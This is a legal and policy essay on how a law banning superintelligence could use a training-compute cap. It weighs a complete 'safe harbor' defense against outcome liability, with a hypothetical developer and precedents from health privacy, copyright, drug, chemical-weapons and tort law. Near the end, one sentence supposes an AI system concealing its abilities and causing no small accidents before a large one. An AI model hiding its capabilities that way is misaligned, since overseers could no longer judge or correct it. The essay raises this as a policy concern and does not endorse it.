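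| 6 times | 36 times | 3.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 256 times | 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold each year, a legislature that wanted the cap to keep permitting the same capabilities would have to cut it below MIRI's 10^24 FLOP within two years. If it falls 16-fold each year, the cap would end up close to the level where MIRI's draft begins monitoring. Enforcement would also get harder, because a model that needs far fewer chips is much easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model that needs 10,000 H100 chips would need only about 1,000 two years later at a 3-fold annual fall, and about 40 at a 16-fold fall.

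These figures may not apply to building superintelligence, or even to approaching it. MIRI's estimate concerns how quickly others can match a model's capability with less compute once somebody has built it. Unlike the pioneer, a follower knows that the goal is achievable, and it may be able to learn from the pioneer's model by distillation. Ho notes that distillation doesn't help in the same way at the frontier. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a 10^25 FLOP model has no larger model to learn from.

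The relevant estimate therefore depends on what the law prohibits. If existing models can automate AI research, as the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill claim, then building a smaller model with that precursor capability is catching up, and the higher rates may apply. Nobody has built a superintelligence to catch up with, so there is no comparable measurement for the permanent ban.

A cap might also slow the improvement of methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to see how much each contributed, and could explain less than a factor of 10. Innovations covered only in other research added less than another factor of 10. Much of the remainder seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones.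 For instance, replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer used in modern language models made training 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

If that pattern holds, some measured progress happened because developers kept training larger models, and a cap would stop that part. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6 a year, the remaining progress could multiply effective compute by only about 2.6 over two years, giving a run at the cap an effective compute of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments below about 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, and Ho points out that they left out post-training. Their result is a good reason to doubt the bottom row of the table, but it is too weak to reassure a drafter about a fixed cap.

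Progress could also be faster than any of these estimates if AI systems do more of the research. The researchers who proposed the chip calculation warn of this, and Company D's model is an example of what worries them.

### Compliance as evidence

Suppose a regulator knows that a developer stayed under the cap but hasn't yet seen any test results. How much should the developer's compliance reassure the regulator? The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

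Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 approach superintelligence and 900 don't. Suppose that 5 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second stay under the cap, so 5 and 810 systems comply, respectively. Before learning whether a system complied, the regulator would put the odds that it approaches superintelligence at 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Learning that it complied changes those odds to 5 to 810, or 1 to 162. This divides the odds by 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent) and lowers the estimated probability from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent.

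Suppose that methods improve until 50 percent of approaching systems fit under the cap, while everything else stays the same. The systems under the cap then include 50 approaching systems and 810 others. Learning that a system complies divides the odds that it is an approaching system by only 1.8, which leaves a probability of almost 6 percent. A safe harbor would now protect 50 approaching systems instead of 5.

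The share of systems approaching superintelligence that fit under a cap can rise quickly. If building one takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, none fits under a cap of 10^25. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 each year, it takes 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, which is under the cap. Compliance in the first year would therefore be very weak evidence about the capability of systems trained under the cap in the third.

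Exceeding the cap remains informative for longer than staying under it. In the first case, 95 approaching systems and 90 others are above the cap, so being above it multiplies the odds that a system is an approaching one by 9.5. In the second case, 50 approaching systems and 90 others are above it, and the odds still rise by a factor of 5. This is a reason to keep using compute to decide which developers to investigate, even after staying under the cap is no longer a good reason to clear one. However, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of them will presumably be ordinary commercial products, and exceeding the cap will become weaker evidence as more such products do so.

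All of these numbers are based on the assumption that developers ignore the cap when choosing how much compute to use, but they will think about it a great deal once exceeding it is illegal. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that even reporting thresholds encourage developers to find ways of using less compute, and a cap backed by criminal penalties should have a stronger effect. If 95 percent of approaching systems and 99 percent of others complied, compliance would divide the odds by only 1.04. The cap might still have done a lot of good by making approaching systems rarer, but that would lower the odds for every developer and wouldn't help a court tell Company D's model from a harmless one trained with the same compute.

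By the time Company D is in court, there will also be test results, which are more direct evidence of what the model can do than its training compute. The compute figure is still evidence of what the engineers could have expected, but its usefulness depends on when they planned the run. An engineer who planned a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the year the legislature set the cap could reasonably have thought it too small to be dangerous, but one who planned the same run two years later would have had good reason to doubt that.

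## Safe harbor: staying under the limit as a complete defense

Under a pure safe harbor, it makes no difference when Company D's engineers planned their run or what they should have expected from it. A legislature could write the rule in one sentence:

> A developer has a complete defense to any proceeding under this Act over a model if it used no more than 10^25 FLOP to train that model, counting every phase of training.

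A complete defense defeats the whole case, while a partial one only reduces the penalty. The defendant normally has to raise and prove it. Company D would produce its training records, the court would check that the compute total was under the limit, and the case would end without the court considering the test results. Because this clause covers "any proceeding", it also stops the regulator from ordering the company to lock the model away. A more cautious drafter could write "any criminal proceeding" and leave the regulator its powers.

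The clause excuses the developer without making the model lawful. Suppose a country bans possession of systems with a precursor capability, and Company D sells the model to another firm there. The buyer didn't train the model, so it has no defense. To protect buyers and investors too, a legislature would have to exclude models under the cap from the ban.

### Thresholds, licenses and immunities

A compute threshold in a statute can trigger duties for developers of larger models without guaranteeing that smaller models are legal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

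Company D's run used 8 percent of that amount, so if this is its only model, the company has none of these duties. But the threshold only determines who has these duties, and being below it isn't a defense to anything else. The law provides that its duties don't "relieve any party from any duties or obligations imposed under other law". If California also banned superintelligence, Company D couldn't cite the 10^26 figure in its defense. The legislature also warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might then need further legislation.

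The same law has a very narrow provision that is close to a safe harbor. A state office may designate a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules then counts as complying with California's to the extent that it follows them. If it doesn't follow them, it violates California's law. This provision lets compliance with one reporting duty satisfy another. A compute safe harbor would go much further, because staying under a limit on an input would excuse a forbidden result.

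A license is permission that an official gives for a particular project, usually after examining it, and the official can refuse or attach conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Sanders–Casar bill would require a license before anyone deployed an advanced system. A run that relies on a safe harbor needs no approval, which makes it quicker and cheaper for the developer but means that no outsider looks at the plan.

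A developer has to qualify for a safe harbor separately for each model by meeting the condition, whereas an immunity protects people because of who they are or what office they hold. Judges, for example, generally can't be sued for their rulings, even bad ones. Lawyers don't always distinguish between the two terms.

### The argument for a complete defense

The following case for protecting Company D is an inference from points that defenders of compute thresholds make, and some of them would reject its conclusion. Heim and Koessler, for instance, don't want criminal law to depend on compute.

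1. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts.
2. Inspectors can check the figure afterwards.
3. Nobody can reliably judge beforehand what the model will be able to do.
4. Heavy penalties for results that nobody could foresee would stop harmless work.
5. Therefore, a developer that stays under the cap should have a complete defense to the ban.

**Measuring compute.** Company D could estimate its total with one multiplication, but it also had to know which operations count. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It also counts "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the model clause above counts only FLOP. Under that clause, a developer that did part of its training in integer arithmetic could leave those operations out of its total and claim the defense for a run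 that exceeded the cap.

A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know whether it is under the cap. Suppose Company D starts from a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the cap, but Company D can't know this unless the original developer discloses its figure. A company that trains from scratch can know whether it is under the cap if the counting rule is well written. For companies that build on other developers' models, the statute would also need to require those developers to disclose their figures.

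Because the developer has to prove its defense, the possible twofold error in outside estimates counts against the developer. A cautious company with poor records would stop at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so that an estimate of twice the true figure would still be within the 10^25 limit. Company D used more compute than that, so it depends on its logs to prove its defense.

A safe harbor also makes accurate inspection more important. Under a cap alone, a developer that hides a third of its computing operations can escape the penalty for exceeding the cap. If staying under the cap is also a defense to the ban, the developer can use the same false figure to escape liability for building a superintelligence. When California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions each year from 2027, it must consider whether outsiders can verify a threshold. A legislature that let a threshold decide guilt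 would have more reason to insist that outsiders can verify it.

**Judging capability beforehand.** Developers often can't predict which abilities a larger model will have, though they have some evidence from earlier models and can test intermediate versions during the run. More importantly, the premise is only about what a developer knows *before* training. Ignorance may excuse Company D for training the model, but not for what it does with the model after reading the test results.

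Without a safe harbor, the risk of liability can stop harmless work. Imagine a company worth $1 billion that could make $20 million from a model for designing industrial chemicals. Its lawyers think there is a 3 percent chance that a court will find a forbidden capability and dissolve the company. The expected loss is $30 million, more than the project would earn, so the company abandons a project that was 97 percent likely to be legal. A safe harbor would remove that expected loss as long as the company stayed under the compute limit.

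The example depends on dissolution being imposed without fault. The criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill require recklessness or intent, so an engineer who couldn't have foreseen the result isn't guilty even without a safe harbor. The engineer may still worry that a jury, knowing how the model turned out, will think the danger was more obvious than it was. A safe harbor would help with that, but it would equally protect an engineer who expected the forbidden capability and trained the model to get it. If juries judge correctly, only defendants like the second engineer need the safe harbor to escape a criminal conviction.

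So the argument reasonably supports protecting developers from penalties for surprises, but it doesn't establish that they need a complete defense, which covers much more.

### Does the defense cancel the ban?

The main objection to a complete defense is that it permits the outcome the law bans. The ban defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and a safe harbor in effect adds "and took more than 10^25 FLOP to train" to that definition. The table shows how this changes a developer's liability.

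| Model | Ban alone | Cap alone | Ban and cap, with a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the cap, no banned capability | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Under the cap, banned capability | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Over the cap, no banned capability | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Over the cap, banned capability | Liable | Liable | Liable on both counts |

The last two columns pick out the same developers, so a ban with a safe harbor doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't already liable under the cap. It can only increase the punishment in the bottom row, for example from a fine for an oversized run to 20 years in prison. The harsher punishment may deter some people, but the safe harbor excuses the models that the drafter added the ban to catch.

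Company D could also use the defense more than once. It could use its model to develop better training methods, train a successor from scratch with another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and repeat the process with each successor. After five models, the company would have used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the cap, but no single model would have exceeded it. Even California's broad counting rule wouldn't add the runs together, because none of the models modifies an earlier one. The company would therefore have a complete defense for each model, even if one turned out to be a superintelligence.

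A defender of the safe harbor can reply, with some justification, that a low enough cap makes this very unlikely. If approaching superintelligence takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, as in the earlier illustration, a cap of 10^25 leaves a 20-fold margin and a cap of 10^24 leaves a 200-fold one. But if methods become six times as efficient each year, the first margin lasts about 1.7 years and the second about three, so cutting the cap to a tenth adds only about 15 months.

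A low cap also forbids more models that are harmless. If the chemical company in the example needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 is certain to end its project, whereas the ban had a 3 percent chance of doing so. The safe harbor was supposed to protect work like this. Lowering the cap makes the defense safer but less useful, and there may be no level at which it is both safe and useful enough.

An outcome that is rare for each developer may not be rare for all of them together. If 300 runs a year stay under the cap and each independently has one chance in 1,000 of producing the banned result, the yearly chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26 percent. At one chance in 100,000, it is 0.3 percent. Whether even that risk is acceptable depends on how bad the outcome would be, and the bill's sponsors would surely reject it for a superintelligence that people couldn't control.

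### Two safe harbors that knowledge can remove

Legislatures can keep safe harbors and still meet part of this objection by attaching conditions that end the protection where it would be indefensible. In two American precedents, the condition is the defendant's knowledge.

**Health records.** Privacy rules under HIPAA, a federal law, restrict how hospitals and insurers share patient records. These rules don't restrict sharing once a record is de-identified, meaning that it no longer identifies anyone, though other laws may still apply. According to the federal health department's *Workshop on the HIPAA Privacy Rule's De-Identification Standard*, a hospital can treat its data as de-identified if it meets two conditions. It must remove 18 types of identifier, such as names, dates and codes for areas with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. It must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could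 use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify a patient.

A hospital might remove all 18 listed identifiers from a patient's record but leave in a description of a bizarre farming accident. The local newspaper has reported the accident and named the victim. The hospital can still release the record under the safe harbor unless its staff know about the article and realize that a reader could connect the two.

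The regulation combines a checklist with a limited inquiry into what the hospital knew. It also restricts attempts to satisfy the list on paper only. For example, a hospital can't keep part of an identifier, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). The equivalent for a compute cap would be a rule against splitting one training run into two and counting the halves separately.

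Instead of using the checklist, a hospital can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A compute law could likewise let a developer rely on an independent evaluation of its model, which would be better evidence about capability than any count of operations. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the health department's guidance accepts some remaining risk of identification even when a hospital applies either method properly. That risk is tolerable when the harm is the exposure of one patient's records, serious as that is, but the hospital rule gives much less support to a safe harbor for something that might disempower everybody.

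Under the HIPAA condition, Company D's defense covers training the model, because the company had no actual knowledge of the forbidden capability at the time. The defense does not cover keeping or using the model after someone at the company has read and understood the final results.

**Copyright.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites from liability when their users upload material that infringes copyright. Under section 512(c) of the copyright statute, a site that stores users' files loses this protection if it actually knows that an item infringes, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, and doesn't promptly remove it. Lawyers call the second kind "red flag" knowledge.

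The leading case on these conditions concerned about 79,000 video clips that appeared on YouTube between 2005 and 2008. Viacom, a media company, and other copyright owners sued, and a district judge ruled for YouTube without a trial. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, Judge Cabranes (2012), writing for a federal appeals court, reversed much of that ruling but agreed that only knowledge of specific infringements removes the protection. YouTube employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of all streams on the site contained copyrighted material. The estimate wasn't enough by itself, because it didn't identify any particular clip that the company should have removed.

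Other evidence was more damaging. One founder's report listed well-known television shows with episodes on the site and referred to "blatantly illegal" content. Another founder argued by email for leaving a CNN clip up until the network complained. The appeals court sent the case back because a jury could infer from this evidence that YouTube knew about specific infringements. YouTube won again in the trial court in 2013, and the parties settled the following year.

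Cabranes explains that actual knowledge depends on what the company really believed, while red-flag knowledge depends on whether the facts it was aware of would have made the infringement obvious to a reasonable person. Suppose the intermediate version of Company D's model starts solving research problems, and the engineer who reads the log thinks it is a fluke. The engineer has no actual knowledge of a precursor capability. But if any competent engineer would have recognized it, the log is a red flag, and the company loses the defense halfway through training. A general belief that models of this size are sometimes dangerous would not be enough under either test.

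The court also held that willful blindness can count as knowledge. A company is willfully blind if it is aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids confirming it. Company D would be willfully blind if its managers saw the log, suspected the truth and canceled the AI research test. However, section 512 doesn't make protection conditional on monitoring, so a website without such suspicions needn't look for infringement. The same provision in a compute law would protect a developer that never tested its models, so a drafter would do better to require the tests.

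Both conditions make the safe harbor less certain. Bloomberg Law's *Viacom v. YouTube Postscript* (2013) described the law as still in flux more than a year after the appeals court's decision. *Who's Leading the Blind?* (2013), a law review article, criticizes the use of willful blindness to remove protection. A developer who chose a safe harbor because one multiplication would settle the legal question would also have to consider how a judge might read its internal emails.

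The comparison with YouTube also favors developers more than it should. Section 512(c) protects a company that stores what other people upload. Company D made its own model, so it is in the position of the uploader, who gets no protection. The section also withdraws protection from a website that profits directly from infringing activity it has the right and ability to control. The court held that such control requires something more than the power to take material down, but a developer that designs, trains and runs a model would have that control on almost any reading.

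The more useful part of section 512(c) for a compute law lets a website that learns it is hosting infringing material keep its protection if it promptly removes the material or disables access to it. A developer could similarly keep its defense by taking the model out of use and reporting it as soon as the tests show what it can do.

### Michigan's defense for approved drugs

Michigan tried something closer to the pure version. A 1995 statute, section 600.2946(5) of its compiled laws, protected a drug maker from product liability if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and the drug and its label complied with that approval when they left the maker's control. No other state protected drug makers so broadly. The defense applied even if the drug turned out to be dangerous, so Michigan patients generally couldn't recover damages over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck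 withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The defense had exceptions for bribery and for fraud. Under the fraud exception, a maker lost its protection if it intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it had to give the FDA, and if the agency would otherwise have refused or withdrawn approval. This exception proved very hard to use. In a separate case in 2001, the Supreme Court held that federal law displaces state claims based on fraud against the FDA. A federal appeals court covering Michigan then decided that a patient could use the exception only if the federal government itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court divided four to four in 2008 and left the conflict unresolved.

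Michigan repealed the defense in 2023, effective February 2024. The statute had lasted almost three decades, so such a rule won't necessarily collapse quickly. But its history is a reason for caution about relying on a fraud exception to control a safe harbor. In a compute law, the equivalent exception would apply to developers that falsify their training records. It would be of little use unless the body bringing the case had access to those records and the authority to prove them false.

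A compute safe harbor would also be more generous than Michigan's in one respect. A drug maker could claim Michigan's defense only after the FDA had examined evidence from trials of that drug. Company D could claim the compute defense without anyone examining its model, because the condition concerns only how the company trained it.

### A clause with conditions

A drafter who took these precedents seriously might add two subsections to the original clause:

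> (2) The defense doesn't cover anything a developer does with a model after learning that the model has a banned or precursor capability, or after seeing results that would make this obvious to a reasonable developer, unless the developer immediately stops all training and use of the model and reports it to the regulator within three days.
>
> (3) A developer loses the defense entirely if it falsifies its training records, or if it avoids a test because it suspects what the result will be.

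Company D's engineers saw nothing alarming until the final tests. If they shut the model down that afternoon and report it by the third day, the company keeps its defense for the training and for holding the model in the meantime. If they set it to work on a successor instead, the company has no defense for that work, even though they trained the model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If an obvious warning appeared in the log halfway through the run, the company also has no defense for the second half of the training.

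This version only partly answers the objection. A model could still acquire a dangerous capability unexpectedly, and someone would then have to decide what happens to it. If the defense still applies to "any proceeding", a company that has reported its model could use the defense to resist an order to destroy the model. The drafter should therefore limit the defense to penalties and damages, so that the regulator can take control of the model while the engineers who reported it remain protected from prison.

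## Outcome liability: the ban applies at any amount of compute

Under outcome liability, Company D can prove that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and still lose. A drafter could write the rule in two sentences:

> Staying under the compute cap is not a defense to a charge of building, possessing or using a prohibited system. A court may consider the developer's use of compute as evidence of what it knew and how much care it took.

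This clause leaves open how much fault the government has to prove. Under strict liability, it doesn't have to prove any. If the statute bans possession of a model that can automate AI research, Company D breaks the law as soon as its model has that ability, even if nobody has tested it. Under a negligence rule, the company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring an intermediate version that had begun to solve research problems. If the offense requires knowledge or recklessness, a prosecutor must show that people at the company knew what the model could do, or saw a serious risk and carried on.

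Legal scholars disagree about whether strict liability or negligence suits AI better. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence, partly because developers don't collect all the benefits of their work. Suppose a model would earn Company D $20 million, bring other people $100 million in benefits, and cause an expected $30 million of harm even if the company took every reasonable precaution. Society would gain a net $90 million from the model. Under strict liability the company would expect to lose $10 million, so it wouldn't build the model. It would build it under negligence, because it would owe nothing if it took those precautions.

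This argument is weaker for superintelligence itself. A legislature that bans superintelligence has already decided that the benefits don't justify the danger, so it has no reason to worry about discouraging people from building it. But it still has reason to avoid discouraging harmless projects, such as the chemical-design model in the safe harbor example.

### Regulatory compliance in tort law

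Courts have heard defenses like Company D's for more than a century in tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a railroad had taken the precautions that a safety statute required at a crossing. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a complete defense to a negligence claim, because legislators can't determine in advance how much care every crossing will need. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) describes how most American courts came to follow this rule.

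The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, takes the same position in section 16. Compliance with a statute is evidence that the defendant wasn't negligent, but a jury may still find that reasonable care required more. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction for claims against suppliers, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*, compliance with government rules is likewise evidence of ordinary care but "not conclusive".

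Breaking a safety statute has a much stronger effect. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks such a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that type of victim. Section 15 excuses a person who took reasonable care to comply. Company D could plausibly claim this excuse if it had built on another firm's model and exceeded the cap because that firm gave it a false compute figure.

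Critics have complained that courts treat violations as decisive but compliance as mere evidence. Geistfeld replies that the two rules are consistent, because a regulation often deals with only some of the risks that a careful person should consider. He uses a standard test for negligence, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

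Suppose the legislature set the cap because very large models are dangerous. Company D's model poses a different danger because better methods have made it just as capable at a smaller size. An independent test halfway through training would have cost $500,000 and removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage. P × L is $1 million, twice the cost of the test, so the company was negligent to skip it. That finding doesn't contradict the legislature's judgment about size, since the legislature never considered this test.

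Geistfeld argues that courts normally treat compliance as a complete defense when regulators have considered all the relevant risks and decided exactly how much safety is enough. Company D would find it hard to argue that the cap was set this way, because a legislature that thought the cap dealt with every danger would have had little reason to pass a ban as well.

A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued for a wider compliance defense, on the grounds that regulators are experts who see a whole industry while a jury sees one accident. That argument is reasonable when an agency has examined a product in detail, but much less persuasive when the legislature set a compute cap before Company D had designed its model.

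Congress has sometimes settled the question in the statute. The Arizona Court of Appeals (2005) quotes a federal law under which compliance with a vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Despite that clause, the Supreme Court in 2000 blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems and the suit would have penalized one of the choices. A developer could similarly argue that Congress set the cap at 10^25 FLOP to leave smaller models free from interference. A drafter who doesn't want that result should state in the statute that the cap gives nobody permission to build a prohibited system.

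### Chemical weapons that aren't on the list

Tort law mostly determines who pays for an injury, so it is only a partial guide to a ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members, is a closer precedent because it combines a general prohibition with lists of specific chemicals. Under the treaty, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

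The treaty's three schedules list chemicals for declaration and inspection, but according to the annex (OPCW, 2019), they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

This mattered for the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet scientists began developing in the 1970s. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but didn't try to get them listed, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping other countries make the agents (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020). In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England. That summer a woman in a nearby town died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same nerve agent. No schedule listed the chemical at the time, but Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the treaty already prohibited using it as a weapon.

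The treaty's members added Novichoks to the strictest schedule on November 27, 2019. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019) and one from Russia (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). From June 2020, members had to declare facilities that made the listed agents and open them to inspectors.

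Small laboratories are exempt from those duties if they make less than 100 grams of the strictest schedule's chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. A laboratory that makes 50 grams for research has nothing to declare. If its director then takes some to poison a rival, the 100-gram limit does not protect him, because it only determines who must report to inspectors. Under outcome liability, a compute cap likewise does not protect Company D.

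The list was soon out of date again. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that wasn't on it. Kelle (2022) reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the chemical combined structural elements of two of the new entries. Four months earlier, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that one of those entries named a single compound and left out its close relatives. They had also urged members to list another family whose description seems to match the agent used on Navalny. Two of the new entries did cover whole families of molecules, so the drafters hadn't been careless. Kelle concludes that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

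The general purpose criterion is harder to enforce than a list, because an inspector who finds an unlisted chemical has to work out what its owner wants it for. After the Navalny poisoning, 45 countries formally questioned Russia and received many documents that, in Kelle's view, didn't address their questions. A ban on AI capabilities avoids part of this problem, because an inspector can test what a model does without establishing anyone's purpose. But the inspector first has to know that the model exists, and a developer under the cap may never have reported it.

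The treaty's rule on components would also be useful in an AI statute. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that each component of a chemical weapon counts as a weapon, even if the components are unassembled and stored separately. A similar rule would cover a forbidden model that a developer trains in separate halves.

### Drugs that resemble listed drugs

American drug law also combines a list with a broader prohibition. A chemist who changes a few atoms in a listed drug may get a new substance that no list mentions but that has much the same effect. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 treats such a substance as a listed drug if somebody intends it for human consumption. Its structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. It must also have a similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim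 or intend that it does. (In the case below, the government accepted that it had to prove both structure and effect.)

Stephen McFadden sold powders known as "bath salts" to a video store owner in Charlottesville, Virginia. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labeled them "not for human consumption" or as free of certain listed drugs or their analogues. The trial judge told the jury that McFadden had to know he was distributing a substance with drug-like effects and intend people to consume it. The judge didn't say that he had to know the substance was controlled, and the jury convicted him.

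The Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that this instruction was inadequate. Justice Thomas explains in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge by showing either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the statute. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference.

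A superintelligence ban could adopt the same two tests. Suppose it covers any model "substantially similar in capability" to a prohibited one, and a model that automates AI research is prohibited. Before the final tests of their model, Company D's engineers don't know what it can do or that it is illegal. Afterward, they know the relevant facts about its abilities, and saying they had read only the section on compute and thought the company was safe wouldn't help them.

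Chief Justice Roberts disagreed about the second test. He thought that a defendant should have to know the substance was controlled, and pointed out that most people don't know which common cough suppressants are controlled drugs (hydrocodone is, dextromethorphan isn't). His objection has some force for a long list of precursor capabilities, since some might look harmless to an engineer, but it is much weaker for a company whose whole business is building AI and whose lawyers have read the statute.

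If liability requires knowledge, compute is also evidence of what the engineers expected, though it won't always help them. If an internal memo proposed stopping at 8 × 10^24 FLOP so that the company could build an automated researcher without attracting attention, that figure would count against them. McFadden's labels could similarly be read as a sign that he knew which laws he was trying to avoid.

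The drug precedent has a serious weakness here, because a chemist can compare a new molecule with a listed one before making it, whereas Company D had to train its model to find out exactly what it could do. There is also no existing superintelligence to compare a model with. The method therefore works better for precursor capabilities, which regulators can measure in existing models.

### Why liability can't wait for harm

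According to Lawfare, AI developers in the United States already owe a general duty of reasonable care and may be liable if they negligently develop, store or release a system that causes physical harm or property damage. The prospect of liability gives them a reason to be careful, but that incentive can fail when the possible harm is very large.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability can deter too little because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose Company D is worth $1 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the danger completely would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company's shareholders more than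 it saved them.

Shavell also pointed out that people who cause harm may escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can prove who was responsible. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI companies' secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability after harm occurs. And if a superintelligence disempowers humanity, there may be no court in which to sue Company D and nobody to enforce a judgment.

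Shavell thought that a combination of regulation and liability was often best. Companies often know more than officials about their own risks, and liability makes them use that knowledge. For AI, this suggests keeping damages for ordinary accidents while giving the government power to act before a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion. He defends negligence law but also wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing their risks.

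The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks tort law can do more than this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which summarizes his proposal, recommends strict liability and wider use of punitive damages (payments beyond the value of the victim's loss). A developer would then have to pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident happens, while it still has money and courts still exist.

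Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 1-in-1-million chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. It also has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $5 million. For the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic risk to equal $10 million, a court would have to award $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident.

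That award is 200 times the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual loss will seldom be constitutional, though courts may also consider the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused. The award also equals Company D's entire value. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 instead, the award would be $10 billion and the company couldn't pay it. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, which helps if an insurer will cover such large sums.

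A more serious problem is that the method depends on a smaller accident happening first. Company D's model hasn't hurt anybody, so no victim can bring a claim. A system that conceals its abilities might also cause no small accidents before a large one. Weil reports that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would accept his plan, but the timing problem remains even if they are wrong.

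Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own systems, as Ramakrishnan argues. An internal report that describes a dangerous ability could become a plaintiff's best evidence. This is especially worrying because society relies on developers to find many of these risks.

### Which earlier act to punish

If the law applies before anyone is hurt, it must identify the conduct it prohibits. The simplest offense is building a superintelligence. Company D isn't guilty of that before or after its tests, because its model is mediocre at most work. This offense might deter some developers, but a prosecutor can use it only after someone has built a superintelligence, which is too late.

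A prosecutor could act sooner by charging an attempt. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from, an attempt generally requires a criminal purpose and a "substantial step" toward the crime. The step must be strong evidence of that purpose. Renting 3,000 chips wouldn't be enough on its own, since companies use that many for many lawful products. A written plan to build a superintelligence, followed by the start of a training run designed for it, would probably be enough.

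Attempt law covers failed efforts to build a superintelligence, but not dangerous systems that developers build by accident. Suppose Company D wanted a better programming assistant and its model turned out to be far more capable than it expected. The company isn't guilty of an attempt because it never aimed to build a prohibited system. Now suppose its directors had planned to create an automated researcher and let it improve its successors until one surpassed human beings. They could be guilty once the run began, even if the model turned out to be useless.

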